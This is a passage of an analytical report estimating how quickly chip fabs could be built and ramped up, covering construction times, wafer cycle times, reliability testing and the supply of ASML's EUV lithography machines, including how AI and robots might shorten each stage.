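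Permits account for part of the gap. According to Patel and colleagues, they take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where the government sets maximum times for some approvals. In the worst cases, a project needs a full federal environmental review. VerWey cites an average of 4.5 years for these reviews across US projects of all kinds between 2010 and 2018, although many fabs never need one.

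### Kumamoto and Arizona

TSMC's first fabs in Kumamoto and Arizona are the usual examples of fast and slow construction. The blog Interconnected reports that workers in Kumamoto finished in 20 months, working seven days a week, when about three years is the usual time for a fab. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* gives nearly five years for Arizona. These figures have different start and end points, and the gap narrows once the counts match:

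| Project | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, first fab | Construction begins, April 2022 | Building complete | 20 months |
| Kumamoto, first fab | Construction begins, April 2022 | Volume production, December 2024 | 32 months |
| Kumamoto, first fab | TSMC chooses the site, November 2021 | Volume production, December 2024 | 37 months |
| Arizona, first fab | Construction begins, 2021 | Volume production, late 2024 | 3–4 years |
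| Arizona, first fab | TSMC announces the project, 2020 | Volume production, late 2024 | 4–5 years |

Asia Business Daily's *How TSMC's Japan Factory Completed in 2 Years* gives the date work started in Kumamoto, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's second Japanese fab reportedly delayed, mass production pushed to 2029* gives the date of volume production there. The Daily Tribune dates the start of construction in Arizona to 2021. From the start of construction to volume production, Arizona took perhaps 4 to 16 months longer than Kumamoto. Arizona was also the harder project, because it makes 4-nanometre chips, while Kumamoto makes 28- and 16-nanometre chips that don't need EUV lithography.

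Even so, organisation clearly played a part. The Taipei Times (2024) credits Kumamoto's speed to efficient government support, strict timetables and a low-cost workforce. In the United States, TSMC clashed with unions and waited for subsidies. TrendForce cites a Taiwanese newspaper whose unnamed sources say that TSMC's building time there has since fallen from about three years for its first fab to between one and a half and two. If so, practice has cut construction time by at least a third without any new technology.

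TSMC's second fab in Kumamoto has not matched the speed of the first. TSMC originally hoped to begin operations at the second fab by the end of 2027, but construction started late, partly because of traffic congestion and other local infrastructure problems. Volume production is now due in 2028. Evidently, a site where one fab was built quickly can still delay the next if roads and utilities don't keep up.

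The second Arizona fab shows that some of the lead time is waiting. The gap between finished building and volume production is at least 27 months, since Wei called construction complete in April 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps Up Overseas Expansion* (2025). The fab's status in April 2026 had suggested a gap of only 15 to 17 months. TSMC scheduled the first tools to arrive in the third quarter of 2026. Crews may have spent part of the time before then fitting out the cleanroom, but TSMC was probably also waiting for demand, since it later brought production forward when orders for AI chips grew. Intel similarly finished the shell of Fab 62, at its own Arizona site, some time before it began installing tools in October 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona* reports.

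TSMC moves faster once the tools start to arrive. Wei has said that certification usually ends about a year later, according to a report on SemiWiki. The second Arizona fab fits this pattern, with tools arriving from the third quarter of 2026 and volume production due a year later.

### How much of the lead time is organisational

The table below gives a rough estimate of how much time better organisation could save with today's technology. It uses Exyte's figures up to handover and adds Wei's year for installing and qualifying the tools. The last column combines the shortest times. It assumes permits and design are ready before the decision to build, and uses Exyte's 12 months for a GlobalFoundries project in Singapore, which Exyte counts from the first foundation pile to the arrival of the first tool.

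| Stage, in months | United States | Taiwan | Fastest pieces combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design before construction | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Construction | 24 | 13 | 12 |
| First tools to volume production | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 31 | 24 |

On these figures, 19 of the 50 months in the United States, or nearly 40 percent, are organisational, meaning that Taiwanese builders already manage without them. From the start of construction, the US project takes 36 months and the Taiwanese one 25, or 31 percent less. VerWey's averages for the 2010s show a 30 percent gap over roughly the same period. The close match is partly luck, since his data include many older and simpler fabs, but it makes a gap of roughly this size more believable.

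The last column is more speculative. GlobalFoundries doesn't make leading-edge chips, and it was expanding an existing site, with a cleanroom little more than half the size of the one in Exyte's typical large fab. Preparing the permits and design in advance also moves that work earlier but doesn't remove it. That would help a company that expected to need a fab, but not one surprised by a sudden AI takeoff.

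Two years is therefore a plausible target for excellent human builders who have prepared well. Builders with unlimited skilled labour might be faster, but nobody has yet tried building a fab that way. Bringing every country up to the best current practice wouldn't cut the lead time to a few months. AI and robots would have to save much more time than that, including in the year after the tools arrive, where there is no evidence that the two countries differ.

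### The comparison with Colossus

xAI built Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, in 122 days, and optimists often cite it as proof that determined builders can ignore normal schedules. According to xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute*, others had expected the project to take 24 months, and the company then doubled the number of processors in another 92 days. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* gives a shorter comparison of around 15 months for other large training clusters.

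It is unclear when the 122 days began. Musk announced in early September 2024 that the cluster was running, which would put the start in early May, but Fortune (2024) reports that xAI selected the site only in June. More importantly, xAI moved into a vacant Electrolux factory instead of putting up a new building, and it often arranged power ahead of the grid's schedule, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories*.

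A fab also needs many things that a data centre can do without:

| | Data centre such as Colossus | Leading-edge fab |
|---|---|---|
| Building | An existing factory hall can be enough | Isolation from vibration, including traffic and railways |
| Air | Cooling | A cleanroom with almost no particles |
| Supplies | Power, cooling and network connections | Also ultrapure water, special gases and hazardous chemicals |
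| Equipment | Thousands of nearly identical computers | About 2,000 tools of many different kinds |
| Partial operation | Each group of computers can start work separately | No wafer is finished until every necessary kind of tool works |
| Testing | Checks on hardware and software | Test wafers through the whole process, then a long ramp |

The difference is greatest after the equipment arrives. At Colossus, training began 19 days after the first rack of computers arrived, according to Nvidia figures that Lockwood cites. At a TSMC fab, the equivalent stage takes about a year. A fab also tolerates faults in its supplies less well. When a gas plant serving the first Arizona fab broke down, impure gas reached the production line and TSMC had to scrap wafers worth millions of dollars, according to Patel and colleagues.

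Colossus is better evidence about a fab's shell, power and cooling, because that work is more like building a data center. xAI finished Colossus roughly four to six times faster than the usual 15 to 24 months. If fab builders in Taiwan achieved the same speed-up, construction would take two to three and a half months instead of 13, and the whole lead time would fall from 31 months to about 21. Even this is generous, because xAI started with an existing building and fab builders would have to put one up.

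## Waiting times set by physics, chemistry and testing

Builders as fast as xAI would still face minimum waiting times, such as for concrete to harden, a machine to settle or a wafer to come out of the line. Some of these come from laws of nature, which fix, for example, the speed of a chemical reaction at a given temperature. Others come from present technology, which a better recipe or machine could change, or from convention, where people have agreed on a waiting time and could agree on a shorter one.

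### Concrete

Concrete hardens because cement reacts with water, and a bigger crew can't speed up the reaction. Engineers usually quote 28 days, the conventional age at which laboratories crush samples to check that the mix has reached its specified strength. Ordinary concrete typically has about two-thirds of its 28-day strength after a week and keeps getting stronger for months. Builders pour the next floor as soon as the one below can carry it, often within days.

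Builders can also change the concrete's chemistry. Rapid-setting cements, which road crews use to repair runways overnight, can carry traffic within hours. Factories can cast columns, beams and floor panels in advance, so that only the foundations and joints have to harden on site. The thick slabs that protect a fab from vibration are more difficult to speed up, because the hardening reaction gives off heat, and a thick slab that hardens too fast can crack as it cools. Concrete also dries much more slowly than it hardens, and some floor coatings peel off if the slab is still damp. Even so, builders could probably keep the unavoidable waiting to about a week, compared with the 13 months that construction takes in Taiwan.

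### Cleanrooms and tools

Clearing the dust from the air of a new cleanroom takes very little time. If fans replace the air n times an hour and the filters catch nearly everything, the number of particles falls as e^(−nt), where t is the time in hours. At 300 air changes an hour, the number falls a thousandfold in less than a minute and a half. Crews need far longer to scrub the surfaces, balance the airflow and wait for sealants and plastics to stop giving off vapours. Robots could scrub around the clock, and suppliers could bake the vapours out of many parts before delivery.

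Tools take longer to settle. Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, received its first EUV machine in December 2024 and made its first test exposures in April 2025, according to Converge Digest (2025). Fierce Sensors' *Rapidus rising* puts the interval at about three months. In that time, crews had to assemble the machine, pump the air out, align the mirrors and let it reach a steady temperature. The temperature must be steady because a ten-centimetre steel part grows by more than 1,000 nanometres for each degree of warming, and the machine has to position patterns to within a few nanometres.

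The published dates don't separate assembly, which better-organised workers could speed up, from settling, which they could not. The physical minimum for this machine is therefore at most three months. Vacuum and temperature usually settle within hours or days, so the minimum may be only a few weeks. All 2,000 tools can settle at the same time, so the total wait is not the sum of their minimum times.

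### How wafers spend their time in the fab

The wafer cycle time is a more serious obstacle because engineers have to wait for it repeatedly. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association put it at about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, as quoted by EmbeddedRelated. Engineers often compare fabs by the days they take per mask layer. Each of these layers has its own mask, the plate that holds the pattern for lithography. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, from 2017, gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days per layer, and 0.8 for the best fabs. EmbeddedRelated compares several such figures and estimates one to two days, probably nearer two. At that rate, a chip with 80 mask layers takes 80 to 160 days.

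For most of that time, the wafer is not being processed. FabTime, which sells fab-management software, divides cycle time into processing, transport and queueing. In the SemiWiki forum thread *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, jms_embedded assumes that cycle time is three to five times the processing time. This implies 5 to 16 hours of processing per layer, or about 17 to 53 days for 80 layers. Even processing time includes some waiting, because wafers travel in lots of 25. Robert Leachman of the University of California, Berkeley told Semiconductor Engineering that a lot may spend 45 minutes at a lithography machine that needs only a minute per wafer.

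A simple rule called Little's law connects the queues to the cycle time:

cycle time = lots in the fab / lots finished per month

If a fab contains 12,000 lots and finishes 4,000 a month, the average cycle time is three months per lot. This calculation holds for any mixture of tools and steps, as long as the fab is running steadily. So a fab with the same output and half as many lots would have half the cycle time.

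Fabs keep so many lots waiting because tools are expensive and work arrives irregularly. A tool that has just broken down needs spare time to catch up, but a manager who has paid hundreds of millions of dollars for it wants it busy. FabTime (2018) estimates the effect for a single tool with this formula:

cycle time / processing time ≈ 1 + V × U / (1 − U)

U is the share of the tool's available time that it spends working. V measures how irregular the arrivals, breakdowns and processing times are. If everything ran like clockwork, V would be zero and there would be no queue. The table shows what happens at two other values:

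| Share of time the tool is busy | Cycle time as a multiple of processing time, V = 0.5 | With V = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 85% | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 10.5 | 5.8 |

Queues grow quickly near full use because a tool has little spare time to catch up. At 85 percent use, it has 15 hours in every 100 to clear a backlog, and at 95 percent it has five. Idle hours before a backlog forms don't help, because the tool can't process wafers that haven't arrived.

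A chipmaker can therefore shorten cycle time by accepting lower output. With V at 0.5, cutting use from 85 to 70 percent lowers output by 18 percent and cycle time by 43 percent. Michael Lercel of ASML told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab with very low use can run at raw processing times. AI might shorten cycle time without reducing output. If better scheduling and maintenance halved V, cycle time at 85 percent use would fall by 37 percent. So most of the cycle time depends on an economic choice, and superhuman AI could shorten it without new physics.

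Semiconductor Engineering reports that cycle times are longer at the start of a new process and fall as it matures. This is despite a new fab having few wafers in it, which should keep queues short when speed matters most. Unfamiliar processes probably break down more often, and engineers stop more lots to examine them.

### Priority lots and single-wafer processing

Chipmakers already prioritize urgent wafers, known as hot lots. Ordinary hot lots go to the front of the queue at each tool. For a few special lots, staff hold tools idle in advance so that the wafers never have to wait. Prioritizing ordinary hot lots mainly shifts waiting onto other wafers. By FabTime's formula, if tools are busy 85 percent of the time and 10 percent of lots are hot, the other lots take about 9 percent longer. If 25 percent are hot, the others take 27 percent longer. The simulations in *Trade-offs in cycle time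 management* also showed steep increases in the average and spread of the other lots' cycle times.

FabTime says fabs commonly aim for about 5 percent hot lots, and recommends running no more than one or two of the special lots at once, because more than that start to delay each other. In July 2024 DIGITIMES reported that Chinese companies were willing to pay TSMC a 40 percent premium for its fastest service.

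Giving priority to the wafers engineers learn from can speed those wafers up, though priority can't speed up a whole fab. Rastogi (1999) simulated lithography tools that handled both development and production wafers. Taking priority away from the development wafers delayed them a lot and did little to help production.

The processing time itself can also fall. Many fabs use furnaces and baths that treat wafers in large batches, so wafers wait for the batch to fill and then go through a slow process. In the early 2000s, the Japanese company Trecenti built a fab that processed wafers one at a time at every step. *Single-Wafer Technology in a 300-mm Wafer Fab*, by Trecenti engineers Ikeda, Nemoto and Funabashi, describes replacing a 10-to-20-minute heat treatment with a 20-second one at the same temperature. New chemicals cut the time for one cleaning step to a tenth. The fab achieved 0.25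 days per layer on a 180-nanometre process.

Semiconductor Digest's *Is total single wafer the fundamental change the industry needs?* gives Trecenti's normal pace as one day per layer, with a record of 25 layers in 5.8 days. It also quotes a consultant, Dean Strausl, who, until he saw the fab, shared the industry's belief that a cycle time of 90 to 120 days was as indisputable as a law of physics. At Trecenti's record pace, 80 layers would take about 19 days, although today's layers are harder to make than those of a 180-nanometre chip.

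Rapidus is now trying the same approach at 2 nanometres. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the company promises a cycle time of 50 days instead of the usual 120, and 15 days for hot lots. The supporting evidence is thin so far. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024), a set of slides by a Rapidus executive, relies on a simulation from 2000 in which single-wafer processing cut cycle time by 40 percent, or by 60 percent with 13 wafers in a lot instead of 25. Converge Digest reports that Rapidus had working transistors 12 days after it started its first lot, but most of a chip's wiring is added after the transistors.

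Single-wafer equipment costs more, and some of the tools get through fewer wafers than batch tools would, as Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* explains. If a fab doesn't buy enough of these slower tools, queues could make its cycle time longer. A company that urgently wanted AI chips might accept the extra expense. A cycle time of two to seven weeks therefore looks possible with technology close to today's, but nobody has yet shown it in volume production of leading-edge chips.

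### Reliability tests

A chip can work on its first day and fail a year later because electric currents gradually move atoms in its wires or its thin insulating layers break down. Chipmakers can't wait years, so they age sample chips quickly in hot chambers. JEDEC's *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), an industry standard updated in 2022, requires 231 chips from three production lots to run for 1,000 hours, or six weeks, at 125 °C or more. None may fail. If 1 percent of all chips were bad, the chance of all 231 passing would be 0.99^231, or about 10 percent. Testing more chips makes the result more certain but doesn't show what would happen later in a chip's life.

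Heat speeds up ageing because most of the processes involved have to overcome an energy barrier, E. The usual estimate is the Arrhenius equation:

acceleration = e^[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10^−5 electronvolts per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvins. JEDEC gives two examples for chips that will run at 55 °C. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, testing at 125 °C speeds up ageing 78.6 times, so 1,000 hours represent about nine years of use. With a barrier of 0.4 electronvolts, ageing speeds up only about 12 times, and the same test represents 1.4 years.

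A hotter test can be shorter. Going from 125 to 150 °C speeds up ageing by a further factor of 3.3 for the higher barrier and 2 for the lower one. EESemi's *High Temperature Operating Life (HTOL) Test* lists 500 hours at 150 °C as an alternative, which matches the twofold speed-up for the lower barrier. The industry has shortened humidity tests much more. Under JEDEC's *Highly Accelerated Temperature and Humidity Stress Test (HAST)*, 96 hours at 130 °C count as at least 1,000 hours at 85 °C, provided the part absorbs all the moisture it can within a day.

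But testers can't keep raising the temperature, because too much heat can change how a chip fails. Texas Instruments' *Reliability testing* notes that accelerated tests usually make failures appear sooner without changing their physics. However, JEDEC warns that excessive heat can open voids in the metal that would never form in normal use. Above 180 °C, it can also suppress a kind of damage that does occur in use, so a weak chip might pass. JEDEC has a separate 1,000-hour test, at a much lower temperature, for another kind of damage caused by fast-moving electrons. A higher voltage speeds up some of the remaining failures.

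The standard test also covers less of a hot chip's life. If an AI processor runs constantly at 85 °C instead of 55 °C, the acceleration factor for the higher barrier falls from about 79 to about 10, and 1,000 hours of testing represent 1.1 years of use. Chipmakers supplement the test with measurements on individual structures on the wafer, which they can stress much harder than a finished chip.

Buyers don't have to wait six weeks for the test to finish. The 1,000 hours are a convention, and JEDEC lets chipmakers and customers agree on other terms. An AI company could install the first chips on the day the test began. Even if the installed chips ran at 85 °C, the test chips would age about ten times as fast for the higher barrier and almost four times as fast for the lower. The test would therefore reveal these kinds of wear before they did much harm in the data centre. The company would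 be risking a few weeks' production, since a flaw found in the fifth week would also affect the chips made in the meantime.

However, testing can't start until the new fab has finished some wafers, because JEDEC requires samples from the same site and process that will make the product. A chipmaker that copies a proven process at least has good reason to expect its samples to pass.

### Learning cycles in the ramp

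The ramp repeats the wafer cycle time over and over. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* estimates that reaching a commercial yield used to take three to six months and now takes about a year at advanced nodes. In simplified form,

time to raise the yield = number of learning cycles × (wafer time + analysis time)

The number of cycles depends on how much each one improves the process. Suppose a new process starts with 0.5 fatal defects per square centimetre. A large AI processor of eight square centimetres then has a yield of e^(−4), or about 2 percent. Raising the yield to 45 percent requires cutting defects to 0.1 per square centimetre. This takes six cycles if each one removes a quarter of the remaining defects, or three if each removes half.

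For the length of a cycle, suppose that test wafers with priority take 50 days and that the analysis and changes to the process take another 10. Six cycles then take 360 days, close to Futurum Group's figure. The next table shows how different improvements would shorten this:

| Change | Cycles | Days per cycle | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 50 + 10 | 360 |
| Instant analysis | 6 | 50 + 0 | 300 |
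| Each cycle removes half the defects | 3 | 50 + 10 | 180 |
| Wafers take 15 days | 6 | 15 + 10 | 150 |
| All of these | 3 | 15 + 0 | 45 |

Faster thinking alone saves only a sixth of the time, because engineers mostly wait for wafers. An AI that could identify several faults from one set of measurements, or choose more informative experiments, would save more because it would need fewer cycles. Extra test wafers also reduce the number of cycles, because engineers can try many changes at once. Single-wafer tools help with this, since they can use different settings for each of the 25 wafers in a lot, whereas a batch furnace treats them all alike. Only shorter queues or faster processing would make an individual wafer finish sooner.

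Parallel testing can't remove every delay. A broken connection that disables every chip can hide a fault in the transistors beneath it until engineers fix the connection. Some failures are so rare that they appear only after thousands of wafers. More tools can produce those wafers sooner, but they won't speed up the discovery of faults that develop as a tool wears over several months.

Engineers can also run some test wafers through a short loop, which includes only the steps under investigation. The research centre NY Creates has a pilot line that can start more than 10,000 wafers a year for full runs or more than 40,000 for short loops, according to its *Infrastructure and Capabilities*. An average short loop therefore seems to use about a quarter of the capacity of a full run. If it also takes a quarter of the time, a 50-day wait falls to less than two weeks. A short loop can't show how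 a change affects the steps it leaves out, so engineers still need some full runs.

These figures are for a new process. A fab that copies a mature process starts with far fewer defects and may need only one or two cycles to match its tools to the original fab's.

### A worked schedule

The effect of the floors on a whole project follows from a short formula. Let F be the total of all the floors on the critical path and W the rest of the work. If AI and robots do the rest s times faster, the project takes

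T = F + W / s

An illustrative project takes 36 months, including 10 months of waiting that faster robots can't shorten. If robots do the remaining work four times faster, the project takes 10 + 26/4, or 16.5 months. At ten times the speed it takes 12.6 months, and at any speed it takes at least 10. Going from ten to twenty times the speed saves only 1.3 months, whereas halving the waiting time saves five.

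The next table replaces the 10 months with estimates for each floor. The cautious column mostly uses current practice. The low column assumes that Rapidus can keep its promise of 15 days, that AI halves the number of learning cycles and that buyers install chips before the reliability test ends. The low column's figures for concrete and tools are guesses.

| Floor, in months | Cautious | Low |
|---|---|---|
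| Concrete | 0.9 (28 days) | 0.2 (one week) |
| Tools settling | 3.0 (Rapidus's EUV machine) | 1.0 |
| First wafers | 1.6 (50 days) | 0.5 (15 days) |
| Reliability test | 1.4 (1,000 hours) | 0 |
| Wafer runs during the ramp | 9.9 (6 × 50 days) | 1.5 (3 × 15 days) |
| Total | 16.8 | 3.2 |

The Taiwanese schedule of 31 months to volume production, plus a one-year ramp, gives a project of 43 months. Subtracting the cautious floors leaves about 26 months of other work. The whole project would then take:

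| Speed of the other work | Cautious floors | Low floors |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 43 months | 29 months |
| 4 times faster | 23 months | 10 months |
| 10 times faster | 19 months | 6 months |
| Unlimited | 17 months | 3 months |

Wafer runs during the ramp make up almost 60 percent of the cautious floors, far more than concrete and reliability tests together. They also account for most of the difference between the columns. If wafers still took 50 days but everything else matched the low column, the floors would total 7.7 months, and at ten times the speed the project would take about ten months instead of six.

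The ramp matters less for a fab that copies a mature process. The project takes 31 months today to reach the start of volume production, and the cautious floors come to 6.9 months. If the rest of the work went four times faster, the project would take 13 months. At ten times faster, it would take nine.

The schedule adds the floors end to end, which is pessimistic because some could overlap. More importantly, it optimistically assumes that all 2,000 tools are ready for delivery as soon as the cleanroom is finished. If the fab has to wait a year for its lithography machines, that year belongs in F.

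## The supply of lithography machines and other tools

New fabs could realistically face a long wait for lithography machines. In October 2026 ASML announced that it would be unable to meet all demand in 2027 or 2028, and some customers already wanted to order for 2030 (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML will be unable to meet AI-driven customer demand in 2027, 2028*). Some finished cleanrooms may therefore stand empty.

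Sometimes machines are available before the cleanrooms are ready. Futurum Group's *ASML Q4 FY 2025 Earnings* reports that in January 2026 ASML expected no supply shortage that year, and planned to ship more machines in the second half partly because customers' cleanrooms weren't ready. In March, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis called cleanrooms the biggest bottleneck for 2026 and 2027 and expected equipment to become the main limit later, in remarks reproduced by Longport. New customers have the longest wait for machines. *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon thinks a newcomer such as Terafab would probably wait "a couple of years" for an EUV machine.

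### How ASML makes an EUV machine

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel divided an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine into four main parts. One is the light source, which is made by Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego. The light source releases droplets of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser. The first two pulses spread the droplet out, and the third heats it until it gives off extreme ultraviolet light.

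Glass absorbs this light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes. Each mirror has many very thin coatings, and a small flaw in the coating or the curvature can ruin the image. Patel roughly estimates 18 mirrors per machine, so 65 machines would need about 1,200. That is too few for ordinary mass production, and Patel describes the work as artisanal.

The other two parts are moving stages, one for the mask and one for the wafer. ASML makes the mask stage in Connecticut and the wafer stage in Europe. The stages accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the force of gravity, yet each layer of the chip has to line up with the one below to within about three nanometres.

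ASML's 5,100 suppliers provide about 80 percent of its materials and components by cost (ASML, *Strategic report*). One missing component can stop final assembly (Jacobs, 2026, *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*).

The published durations cover only parts of the process:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Order to delivery (Epoch AI's estimate) | 12–18 months |
| Assembly and testing at ASML, included in the above | About 22 weeks until recently, with a target of 15–16 |
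| Delivery to first test exposure (Rapidus) | 3–4 months |

The assembly times come from ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, quoted in Welingelichte Kringen's *ASML breidt productiecapaciteit uit om aan grote vraag te voldoen*. He said testing makes up much of the factory work. ASML then takes the machine apart and flies it to the customer on several planes for reassembly. Since assembly takes less than half the time between order and delivery, most of the wait is probably for parts or a place in the queue.

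### ASML's output and plans

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024, according to ASML's *Financial performance*. The 2025 total included 44 standard machines and four High NA machines, a newer type that gathers light from a wider angle and prints finer patterns. In its July 2026 results, ASML (2026) said it could make around 65 standard EUV machines that year. It planned to increase capacity by 30 percent for 2027, to about 85, and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028, to about 110. By October it was considering perhaps a dozen more, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

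ASML can make about 65 EUV machines a year. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). Published arguments about AI and chip production sometimes give the annual figure as quarterly output, which overstates the supply fourfold. The mistake is easy to make because ASML sold 67 new lithography machines of all types in the first quarter.

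ASML may sell far fewer machines than it plans to be able to make. It once aimed for the capacity to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025, almost twice what it sold that year. SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030* questioned at the time whether there would be enough demand. The current plans are better supported, because customers want more machines than ASML expects to make.

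### How many fabs a year's output can equip

The number of EUV machines a fab needs depends on how many layers they print and how fast they work. Patel assumes a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time, which gives about 49,000 exposures a month. Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math*, a less authoritative source, gives 20 to 22 EUV layers for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. With 20 layers, a fab that finishes 25,000 wafers a month needs 500,000 exposures a month, or about ten machines.

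An older, less favourable estimate by SemiAnalysis was that ten machines could support only about 15,000 3-nanometre wafers a month. At that rate, a fab making 25,000 a month would need about 17 machines. Machines have become faster since then, but the estimate is useful as a cautious value.

Logic fabs, which make processors, also have to share the machines with memory fabs. Logic accounted for 54 percent of ASML's machine revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it also received 54 percent of the EUV machines, a year's output would equip this many logic fabs of 25,000 wafers a month:

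| Year | EUV machines | For logic | Fabs, at 17 machines each | Fabs, at 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (sales) | 48 | 26 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| 2026 (capacity) | 65 | 35 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 2027 (planned) | 85 | 46 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| 2028 (under investigation) | 110 | 59 | 3.5 | 5.9 |

So ASML's 2026 capacity is enough to equip two or three new medium-sized logic fabs, even if robots could put up buildings for many more. Musk has talked of eventually making a million wafers a month at Terafab, which would take 400 to 670 EUV machines on these figures. Patel estimates that the whole industry has 250 to 300.

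These machines last a long time, so each year's production adds to the stock. ASML's plans would increase the total from 275 machines to about 535 by the end of 2028. That is continuous growth of 22 percent a year, the same rate that Davidson estimated for chip production using quite different evidence. The match is partly luck, and faster machines would raise output further, but it suggests that his estimate is reasonable for an industry that still depends on today's toolmakers.

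Patel calculates that the chips for one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin processors, used in AI data centres, require about two million EUV exposures. One machine can make about 590,000 a year, so supplying a gigawatt a year takes about three and a half machines. Sixty-five machines would add almost 19 gigawatts to yearly production if all of them made AI chips. Patel expects about 700 machines by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts a year on the same assumption.

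### What it takes to double production

ASML can achieve much of its planned growth by assembling machines faster. If it builds 65 machines a year and each takes 22 weeks, about 27 are in assembly at any time. If each took 15.5 weeks, the same space would produce about 92 a year. The figure of 65 may already reflect some of that improvement, since Dassen said assembly took 22 weeks a few quarters earlier. ASML told analysts that the 30 percent increases would require no new cleanrooms, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

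Larger increases in output eventually require new buildings at ASML or its suppliers. KSL's *Analysis-ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* reports that ASML began work on a plant in Eindhoven in September 2026, and that its first phase should open no earlier than 2029. Zeiss opened the first building of an expansion at Oberkochen in July 2026, four years after breaking ground, according to *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* (James, 2026). ASML's annual report for 2025 had named Zeiss's capacity as a limit on ASML's output, but in October ASML chief executive Christophe Fouquet told investors that neither Zeiss nor ASML's other suppliers were the limiting factor. The new building may have helped, but a larger increase in ASML's output could make optics the limit again.

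New buildings also need skilled workers. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on EUV optics and says that suppliers can't train replacements quickly.

These delays add to the fab's own if demand rises unexpectedly. Suppose that a Taiwanese chipmaker decides to build a fab, and that ASML's existing output is already taken. The fab's cleanroom is ready in month 19, and volume production normally follows a year after the first tools arrive. A new ASML plant takes at least 28 months to build, going by Eindhoven, and a new optics building takes 48, going by Oberkochen. Allowing five months to assemble the first extra machine gives:

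| What has to expand | Machine arrives | Cleanroom waits | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 19 | 0 months | Month 31 |
| ASML's assembly plant | Month 33 | 14 months | Month 45 |
| Zeiss's optics plant | Month 53 | 34 months | Month 65 |

If robots built the fab four times faster but nobody sped up the toolmakers, the last two rows would still end in months 45 and 65, and the cleanroom would sit empty for longer. If robots also built the toolmakers' plants four times faster, volume production would begin in month 24 or 29.

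The table leaves out permits for the new plants and the time to equip them and polish the first mirrors, so it may be too optimistic. On the other hand, Zeiss planned its building before the current shortage and may not have been in a hurry. Meanwhile, existing plants would keep delivering machines, so a chipmaker that could outbid its competitors might not have to wait.

Some of the delay comes from suppliers' caution. The three and a half EUV machines needed to make a gigawatt of AI chips cost about $1.2 billion, whereas the data centre costs about $50 billion. Buyers could afford far more EUV capacity, but suppliers remember earlier booms that ended badly. Patel says that each company expects somewhat less demand than its customer does, so the companies furthest from the final buyer expand least. In March he predicted that ASML would reach about 100 machines a year by 2030, but four months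 later ASML was looking into making 110 in 2028. Suppliers can evidently expand faster once they believe in the demand, and large down payments or guaranteed purchases could convince them sooner.

### How AI could relieve the shortage

The quickest way to add lithography capacity would probably be to get more output from machines that chipmakers already own. ASML's current standard model is rated at 220 wafers an hour, 37 percent more than its predecessor, and ASML has been upgrading machines in customers' fabs. If AI helped raise the output of all 275 installed machines by 37 percent, the gain would equal about 100 new machines, or more than a year and a half of production at the 2026 rate.

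A larger gain may be possible, since Patel's 75 wafers an hour is only about a third of the rated speed. According to an analysis on SemiWiki, installed EUV machines either stood idle more than 60 percent of the time or often averaged fewer than 40 wafers an hour. AI could reduce idle time through better scheduling and maintenance. But slow exposure has a physical cause. If the light-sensitive coating on the wafer gets too little light, random variations in where the light lands cause defects. Faster exposure therefore needs a more sensitive coating, a process that tolerates the variations or a brighter light source.

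ASML has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, about twice the power Patel gives for current machines. Jacobs reports that stronger sources will take years to deploy fully. Even then, a fab gains little from faster lithography unless its etching, cleaning and measuring tools keep up.

AI could also help ASML build machines faster. ASML already uses AI to plan the order of assembly steps, and Dassen thinks the company can shorten its test procedures without reducing quality. Better predictions of which tests will find faults would help. But a fault that ASML misses would have to be found and repaired in the customer's fab, where it could hold up the whole production line.

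Redesigning the machine to have fewer difficult parts might eventually save more time. The history of High NA suggests that people would take a long time to do this. ASML shipped the first High NA machine in 2023, after years of development, but Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use the type in production from 2028 and TSMC from 2030. The delay was partly because chipmakers doubted that the machine was worth twice the price. Larger masks could make High NA machines 40 percent more productive, but ASML's target for them is 2033, according to TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026). Superhuman AI could shorten the design work, but someone would still have to build prototypes, expose wafers and find the faults. Start-ups with other designs would have to go through the same steps.

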